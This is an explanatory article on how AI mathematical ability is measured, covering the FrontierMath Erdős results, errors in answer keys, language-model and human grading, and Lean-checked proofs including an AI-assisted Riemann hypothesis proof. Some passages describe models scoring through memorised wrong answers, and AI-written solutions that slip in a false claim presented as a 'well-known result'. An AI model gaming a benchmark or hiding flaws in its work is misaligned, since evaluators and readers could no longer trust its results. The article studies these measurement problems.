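Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model has Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access. Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

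Astra proved problem 126, which concerns how many primes divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} has the pair sums 3, 4 and 5, which are divisible by the primes 2, 3 and 5. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán showed that a set of *n* numbers always produces at least a constant times log *n* primes. Erdős later asked for a proof that the number of primes grows faster than log *n*, and Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √*n*.

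It also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which concerns infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable. In any part of such a network, deleting a few links lets you colour the points with two colours so that linked points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with the size of the part. Astra showed that three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough.

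Epoch AI initially undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that ran to the $300 limit had really used between $545 and $572. Epoch AI later recalculated every cost and disallowed a third solution, which had cost $405. The failures still count, since an attempt that fails with a larger budget would also have failed with a smaller one. But when Astra had spent a real $300, its budget display still showed about $140 remaining. With the correct figure, it might have paced its work differently and solved more.

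Two successes against none is weak statistical evidence that Astra is better. If two models were equally good and solved two conjectures between them, one model would solve both about half the time. Astra's repeated attempts are more convincing, because it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300, while each of the other models failed on both.

These repeats were part of a less systematic series, with larger budgets and different settings, that brought Astra's total to five:

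| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and the main run cost about $20,000. The $20,000 figure is consistent with 68 attempts at a real cost of $300 each, but at the prices Astra actually incurred, the main run must have cost more than $35,000. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and none succeeded.

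Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} does slightly better, because its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

### How much invention the solutions needed

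The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline in a few lines. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that any network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*.

Take a network with *m* links and consider all the ways to list its points in order and then pick a link from the first point to a later one. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders. Adding up the links at every point counts each link twice, so there are 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways in all. The main step is an argument by induction, which shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the network, there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. Hence

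2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

and dividing by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more links than this must therefore contain every such tree.

Mathematicians had proved many special cases of this conjecture over six decades, so it was not neglected. Yet the proof uses only counting and induction, so the age of an open problem is a poor guide to how much new theory its solution needs. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and says it will take some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

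Good mathematics can also score low, because some proofs are far harder to write in Lean than others. OpenAI's written solution to the unit distance problem was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. FrontierMath Erdős also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians might see no need for further work on the conjecture after such a result.

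### How the choice of conjectures sets the score

Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus had earlier attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. This is close to Astra's 3%, but the two percentages could represent very different achievements, because the 353 statements were whatever contributors had translated so far, including fragments and variants of problems. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

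The contrast with OEIS Open is even greater. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where anyone can submit entries for volunteer editors to approve. With $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%. On a random subset of 100, with $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43. Both models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős with a larger budget. All of these conjectures were open and required a formal proof.

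Google's model Gemini picked the 492 conjectures from 2,649 candidates and was told to leave out famous problems. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry lists no outside literature on the sequence. Most have probably received little attention. An AI agent translated the conjectures into Lean. Nobody has checked all the translations, and a mistranslated conjecture is often easier to resolve than the original. The 44% is good evidence that models can settle obscure conjectures without help, at an average of about $10 per success in the $50 run, but we can't use it to predict how they will do on problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades.

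Bloom's set may have the opposite bias. People had been trying AI systems on his website's problems for at least a year before he made his selection, and he chose only from those still open. The set therefore excludes any difficult problem that earlier models had solved, which makes it harder than a sample of the important problems Erdős posed.

### After a problem is solved

Open problems resist contamination only until someone publishes a solution. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the release's results to an unreleased internal model and reports that, on average, each used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. But 17 out of 68 is not that model's score,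 because the count includes other solvers' results and OpenAI didn't work under the benchmark's limits.

None of the solutions had appeared before June 2026, the latest training cutoff of the models Epoch AI had tested. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to leave out conjectures solved before their training cutoffs and compare all models on the rest. This works only if the developer had no access to a solution before it was published. A company whose internal model proves a conjecture could train its next model on the proof before publishing it, and the publication date would not reveal this.

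Filtering also removes the easiest conjectures first. A model whose training data includes all 17 solutions can be tested only on the other 51. Astra's two official successes are among the 17, so its score on the remaining conjectures falls from 3% to zero, the same as the four models it had beaten.

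## How often is the grading itself wrong?

Even a test whose problems no model has seen can give misleading scores if its answer key is wrong. Developers were quoting FrontierMath scores long before Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems in June 2026. Written proofs can be graded without an answer key, but the people and models that grade them also make mistakes.

### The FrontierMath audit

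At launch, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% but used 10% as a cautious figure. On May 11, 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, it released version 2 on June 12.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
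|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". Epoch AI's earlier estimate covered fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and mistakes in the stored answer or checking program. A newsletter article, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, lists lost minus signs, off-by-one answers, and correct solutions copied incorrectly into the checking code. It adds that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors. The article gives no source for these details, though they fit Epoch AI's description.

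A smaller round of corrections in January 2026 shows how such errors affect individual models. Epoch AI found that its grader for one Tier 4 problem was faulty and that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. It also repaired the statement of another Tier 4 problem, which two versions of GPT-5.2 then solved. The tier had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. One of the public sample problems also contained a mistake, and several models had given 281,718,171,540, the right answer to the question as written.

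In version 2, scores rose across the board, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Simple arithmetic explains both. If 30% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect solver still gives the true answer every time, so it fails on that 30% and scores about 70%. In general, let *e* be the share of stored answers that are wrong and *a* the share of problems that a model can solve. If the model practically never matches a wrong stored answer, then

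score = (1 − *e*)*a*

Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the models' ranking stays the same but the gaps between them narrow. With *e* = 0.3, models that can solve 90% and 80% of the problems score 63% and 56%.

Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not comparable. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new one. If a third of the old answers were wrong, GPT-5.4 Pro could solve about 75% of the problems, and the corrections would account for about 25 of the 37 points between the two scores. This estimate is rough because errors may have been more common among the hard problems, and models may have been able to answer some of the faulty ones.

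The errors also undermine a forecast that Epoch AI made in October 2025 from its pooled runs. The share of the 290 private problems that GPT-5 solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, with smaller gains at each doubling. Adding other models' runs still left 125 problems unsolved. Epoch AI picked ten of these at random, gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and got no correct answers. It estimated that all the models together would solve less than 70% of the problems, however many times they were run. It attributed ten percentage points of the missing 30 to errors and the other 20 to problems beyond the models' reach.

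But if a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors, those roughly 97 problems made up most of the 125 that went unsolved. In that case, the grader may have rejected any correct answer to seven or eight of the ten that GPT-5 retried. Errors in the answer key probably account for much of the ceiling on scores.

### How a wrong key can raise a score

A wrong stored answer usually makes a model look less able than it is, because the model gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer. FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess, so a model seldom does this by chance. But it can make the same mistake as the problem's author if the mistake is an easy one to make. For example, a 100-metre fence with a post every metre has 101 posts. If the author stored 100, only a model that made the same mistake would get credit.

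With 30% of the answers in the key wrong, a model that had memorised the whole key in training would score 100%, 30 points more than a perfect solver. This matters because OpenAI had most of the solutions. There is some evidence against large-scale memorisation. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, the record in March 2026, was well below what a perfect solver could have scored. Scores also rose when Epoch AI corrected the key, but they would have fallen for a model that relied heavily on memorised wrong answers. A few memorised answers could still have gone unnoticed, because the points gained from the corrections would have hidden the points lost.

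### Did secrecy let the errors last?

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that was more open than FrontierMath's and took a few months. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 public questions with final answers. All contributors could read each other's questions and the models' attempts, which led to several corrections. An AI review then flagged 16 possible errors. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three. During later test runs they corrected four more answers, and in three of those cases the corrected answer was the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

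Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the problems, though. The faulty public problem in FrontierMath belonged to a set dated February 2025, and Epoch AI fixed it eleven months later. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a public benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks. The maintainers' update had left 47 of those 68 unchanged.

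| Test | Access | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly private | Errors in 147 of 350 problems (42%) |
| BIRD (database queries) | Public | Errors in 68 of 200 sampled tasks (34%) |
| Omni-MATH | Public | 647 of 4,428 problem statements needed editing (14.6%) |
| Leipzig questions | Public | 12 questions revised, 3 removed, 4 more answers corrected |
| UGMathBench | Public | About 2.7% unusable |

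The rates measure different things. Ballon and colleagues counted formatting repairs among their 647 edits to Omni-MATH and did not check the stored answers systematically. The undergraduate exercises in *UGMathBench* (2025) come from a homework system, and some refer to variables defined only in an earlier exercise. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of substantial noise in Humanity's Last Exam but gives no error rate for its mathematics questions.

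Secrecy probably helped FrontierMath's errors last, but careful checking seems to matter more than publication for finding errors. Epoch AI found them without publishing anything, by having models and people recheck the problems. The forum post *Every benchmark is broken* recommends such AI audits, followed by small numbered updates so that testers only have to rerun models on the tasks that changed.

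Selecting difficult questions can also raise the error rate. Stump and colleagues accepted a question only if at most three of five models answered it correctly, and a question with a wrong stored answer easily passes that filter. For example, if 10 of 100 draft questions have wrong stored answers and models solve 54 of the other 90, dropping those 54 leaves 46 questions and raises the error rate from 10% to 22%. Contributors to FrontierMath's Tier 4 likewise earned money only for problems that o4-mini failed to solve. But Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than the other tiers, so this filter can't be the main explanation for FrontierMath's errors.

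An audit that starts from disagreements between models and the answer key is biased, because it finds the wrong answers in the key that lowered models' scores and misses those where a model made the same mistake as the author. Nearly every correction therefore raises scores. Agreement among models doesn't prove the key wrong either, since Schmitt and colleagues saw different models independently take the same invalid shortcut. Human review, such as Epoch AI's, is the main protection against these errors. Tier 4's corrected key probably has few errors left, since GPT-6 Astra's answers later matched it on 40 of 41 problems.

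### What a right number leaves out

Even when the answer key is correct, some final answers are easy to guess. Stump and colleagues asked for questions whose answers could not be guessed, but several of the questions turned out to have only a few plausible answers.

On a final-answer problem, a model can also be marked correct for extending a pattern that happens to hold. The running totals of the odd numbers begin 1, 4, 9, 16, and anyone who recognises the squares can say, without a proof, that the first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000,000. Other patterns break after a few cases. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not the 32 that doubling would predict.

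Models that can run code can also compute the value by brute force or try candidates until one fits. One problem in IMProofBench asks for a closed formula for the number of certain graphs with three edges, as a function of a whole number *g*, and then for the values at *g* = 3, 8 and 10,000. One model found a closed formula, and the human grader gave it full marks. Another got two points out of three for a formula that still required adding up terms from 1 to *g*. A computer can add 10,000 terms in an instant, so checking only the three values would not distinguish the two solutions.

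IMProofBench grades full solutions and final answers side by side. The 2025 version had 39 problems, of which GPT-5 solved 22% and Grok-4 solved 19%. The current version has 77 problems. Schmitt and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, gives a complete solution to 49%, while it scores 75% on the final answers. The 26-point gap is approximate because only some problems have subquestions with final answers.

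For individual solutions, the correlation between the final-answer score and the human grade is 0.51. Squaring this gives 0.26, so final answers account for only about a quarter of the variation in the grades. They are a reasonable way to rank models with little effort, but a poor guide to whether a particular argument is sound. Inconsistency in the human grading explains part of the mismatch.

### Language models as graders

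A program can compare two whole numbers, but it may take real mathematics to decide whether two formulas are equal. One problem in Omni-MATH has the stored answer

min(*n*, 1) + min(*n* − 1, 3) + min(*n* − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2*n* − 1)

GPT-5 answered with *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 4 the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. The two expressions agree for every *n*. Omni-Judge, the small model that Omni-MATH's creators trained as its grader, marked the answer wrong because only one of the expressions involved rounding.

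Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with a newer grader, GPT-5 mini, on GPT-5's answers to 4,181 problems. The graders disagreed on 338 (8%). Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and excluded 14 because the problem or its stored answer was flawed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining 86. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 280 of the 338 disputed answers, or about 7% of all 4,181. Both graders may also have been wrong on some answers where they agreed.

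An error rate of 7% is still large when the leading models are only a few points apart. Switching graders moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place and changed one model's score by 12 points on the hardest quarter of the problems. In 28 cases, GPT-5 correctly said that it could not solve a problem because a figure was missing. One grader, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other, Omni-Judge, marked 27 wrong.

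Judging a whole proof is harder. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs for university-level problems, had experts check each one, and asked models to judge them.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
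| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

These figures probably understate how well the models would grade ordinary proofs, because the researchers deliberately kept plausible proofs on which a smaller model had given conflicting verdicts. On proofs like these, the choice of grader can matter more than the quality of the system that wrote them. If 40% of a system's proofs are valid, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 96.4% of those and 62.1% of the invalid ones, for a score of

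0.4 × 0.964 + 0.6 × 0.621 ≈ 76%

GPT-5.5 would give the same proofs a score of 48%. The problem is worse for open problems, where valid proofs are rare. If one proof in ten is valid, GPT-5.5 would accept about 32% of the proofs, and three-quarters of the accepted ones would be wrong.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions and harmless notation. Strict instructions may encourage this. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) has the model stop at the first incorrect step, so it could fail a sound proof over an easily fixed slip. Kong and colleagues had their experts read to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, much as First Proof's referees distinguished major from minor revisions.

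A grader can also reject an invalid proof without properly identifying what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues required its explanation to match the experts' analysis as well.

Several projects try to reduce grading errors by collecting more than one verdict. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, checks cited results against their sources, then accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 graders pass it. Experts audit selected cases. In the table, a single GPT-5.5 grader accepts 26.7% of invalid proofs. If the three graders erred independently at that rate, at least two would accept an invalid proof 18% of the time.

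Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader on about 2,000 expert annotations and accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all approved it. A single pass approved 23% of invalid proofs. All eight approved 15% of them, because they kept overlooking the same flaws. If their mistakes had been independent, all eight would have approved only about eight invalid proofs in a million. The trained grader still did better than GPT-5.5 on the 94 proofs held back for the comparison. It accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5.

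### Human graders

Mathematicians also disagree when grading. In IMProofBench, each problem's author grades the solutions for no, minor, major or full progress, without knowing which model wrote them. Schmitt and colleagues had other judges regrade a small sample. The two graders gave the same mark in 56.2% of cases and were within one step of each other in 89.6%. In the rest, they differed by at least two steps, for example between minor progress and a full solution. First Proof's referees agreed more often in June, but their decision was coarser.

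Human graders are worth this trouble because errors in AI-written solutions are often well hidden. Schmitt and colleagues found that a typical faulty solution contains a single false claim or extra assumption that makes the problem much easier, sometimes introduced as a "well-known result". The problem's author knows where the difficulty lies, so they have a good chance of noticing when a solution avoids it.

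Because experts have limited time for grading, IMProofBench uses a program to grade the 129 subquestions, and an administrator checks the results. This automated part covers many more models than the ten with human grades. Problem authors do not always return to grade a new model, and GPT-5.4 had only 39 graded solutions. The team estimates the missing marks statistically, from how difficult each problem was for other systems and how well the new model did on other problems. The leading models' scores have standard errors of about seven points, so GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% to 46%, could easily be due to chance.

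## What does a computer-checked proof settle?

A program checks every step of a formal proof, so the check doesn't rely on referees, who disagree about written proofs, or on language models, which accept too many bad ones. People still have to decide whether the program checked the right statement. Even if it did, the check doesn't show how the proof works or who deserves credit for it.

### How Lean checks a proof

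Lean is a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double (n : ℕ) : n + n = 2 * n := (Nat.two_mul n).symm
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that, for every natural number *n*, *n* + *n* equals 2 × *n*. The rest is the proof. It takes a theorem from Lean's library, `Nat.two_mul`, which states that 2 × *n* = *n* + *n*, and swaps the two sides. The library theorem has its own proof, which uses the definitions of addition and multiplication. All the references eventually lead back to definitions and a few axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

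A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof obeys Lean's rules. The author may have found the proof by guessing, running a search program or asking a language model, but the kernel will still reject it if any step is wrong.

Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). An author can cite these theorems instead of proving them again.

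FrontierMath Erdős grades its submissions with Comparator, a stricter checker from the organisation that develops Lean. The tester supplies a trusted copy of the statement, and the model supplies a proof. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Comparator accepts the proof only if it meets three conditions:

- It proves exactly the trusted statement, and every definition that the statement depends on is also identical to the trusted version.
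- It uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. One of these, for example, lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. A step left unfinished counts as an extra axiom, so the proof fails.
- The kernel accepts the whole proof when it rechecks it from the beginning, in isolation from the machine on which the model worked.

The tester still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation. Kernels can have bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers therefore recommend running several checkers written by different people, since such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation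 of mathematics, is sound.

### Does the formal statement match the problem?

A statement can satisfy all of Lean's rules and still be the wrong one. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, gives an example much like this one in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog:

```
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Written in Lean, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is different from *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* greater than 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring that *a*, *b* and *c* are not all zero would not fix it, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The correct version requires *a* and *b* to be positive.

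Nobody could prove the faulty version, so anyone who tried would soon discover the mistake. But a benchmark that accepts disproofs as well as proofs would give full credit for a one-line counterexample. OEIS Open is exposed to this error because its translations are only partly checked. For FrontierMath Erdős, volunteers had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures for a public collection. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

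Sometimes the original problem is ambiguous, as with Erdős problem 741, which depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set is the value that its share of the whole numbers up to *N* approaches as *N* grows, but the share doesn't always approach a single value. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 111 of the first 199 whole numbers, or 56%, but still only 111 of the first 999, or 11%. The share keeps swinging between about these two values as *N* grows, so the set has no exact density. It does have an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, which are the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning.

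Problem 741 is about any set *A* for which the sums of two members have positive density. Erdős asked whether you can always split *A* into two parts so that the sums within each part have positive density too. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus disproved this for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. So the answer to Erdős's question is no, yes or unknown, depending on which kind of density he meant. Lean can certify the first two answers, but it can't determine which kind he meant.

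An expert can read the Fermat example in a minute. Other statements are much longer, because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Another hard case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it in October 2026. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had accidentally left out a group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition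 that accidentally let in too many groups, because that mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

The formal theorem may also be weaker than the one in the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers is a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so readers are at fault if they assume that Lean has checked a paper's main result because the paper comes with Lean code.

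A proof can also contain more than its formal statement. The Lean theorem for problem 74, on nearly two-colourable networks, does not specify how fast the permitted number of deletions can grow. Adamczewski and Bloom read GPT-6 Astra's argument and found that it appears to work for about log *n* / log log *n* deletions in a part with *n* points, a stronger result than the one Lean certified.

### The Riemann hypothesis

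The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 is the largest test of these methods so far. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to *x* stays very close to the value given by a known formula.

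Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, so Alpöge did not have to translate it himself. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 as a precaution, because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

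The proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code that humans have ever written. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The statement answers four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any such claim:

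| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version | Yes |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people rebuilt it | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers examined the exported proof | All accepted it |

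Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the individual runs. A checker written in Rust took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Older versions of two checkers could not process the file because they did not support one construction in it. They did not find the proof invalid, and the current version of con-leche accepted it. The mathematician Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

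The release also proves a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Sutherland's checks cover this result too, but the joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the release states the generalisation in its own lines, so a reader can't rely on Mathlib's earlier vetting and has to examine them closely.

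Changing a single symbol in those lines can make the statement false. The sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, is one of the simplest L-functions and equals the zeta function times (1 − 2⁻ˢ). The second factor is zero when *s* = 2π*i*/ln 2, about 9.06*i*, so the L-function has a zero there, with real part 0 instead of 1/2. The formal statement excludes such points by considering only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0, and it would be false if it said "at least 0" instead.

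### Understanding and credit

When Alpöge released the proof, there was no readable account of it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well mathematicians had digested them. A result about the Euler equations for fluids, which has a readable written proof, ranked first. A result about the Navier–Stokes equations ranked second, since its general strategy was clear but the paper needed more work. The Riemann hypothesis result ranked last. Because all three have Lean proofs, the ranking reflects differences in how well the proofs are understood rather than in how certain they are.

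Alpöge initially said that the proof in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the text was about 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein soon posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide, a working draft, reduces the theorem to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader who wants to be certain of those hypotheses must rely on the Lean code.

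The outline is becoming clear all the same. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. Deep results from number theory give an upper bound for certain weighted sums over the primes. On arbitrarily late stretches, the sums grow hardly faster than √*x*.
2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would be incompatible with this bound, so there are no such zeros.
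3. The remaining zeros come in pairs, *s* and 1 − *s*. A zero with real part less than 1/2 would have a partner with real part greater than 1/2, which stage 2 has excluded, so every remaining zero has real part exactly 1/2.

The difficulty is in the first stage. After a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work in the Langlands program, a set of theories connecting number theory with symmetry. This suggests that much of the theory already existed, contrary to what Litt expected in January. Establishing which ideas are new will take longer.

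The original length also turned out to be a poor measure of the argument. Jay (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, that volunteers who tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%. Then, on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewrite, made with Claude, that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein found that it passed all six checkers he ran. Jay converts the new length to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the conversion relies on Alpöge's joke. Starting from 60,000 pages instead, the same arithmetic gives about 310. Both numbers are rough guesses, since denser code may need more explanation per line.

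The checks don't show who deserves credit for the proof, because Lean would accept the same file whether a person, a model or both had written it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting towards the full problem and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a specialist can achieve with Claude, but much weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone.

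Before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Proofs that nobody has formalised

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalised hypothesis without AI. Within hours, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, readers using several AI models had reported problems. When someone reports a problem in a written proof, people still have to work out whether it is real and whether the author can repair it. Even if the readers had found nothing, the draft would have needed a long review.

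AI-written papers have the same weakness. Buzzard counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code. That is under 1%, but the actual error rate may be higher because this figure includes only mistakes that someone has already found.

Referees can easily miss a wrong sign. If *a* < *b*, then −*a* > −*b*, but a tired reader may not notice that an author has written −*a* < −*b*. Lean would reject that step because no rule derives −*a* < −*b* from *a* < *b*. A formal check of the main theorems would therefore have caught the error.

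### What the format costs

Formal proofs used to take a lot of labour. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He could finish only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

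Individual researchers can now take on smaller formalisation projects. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalise their own results.

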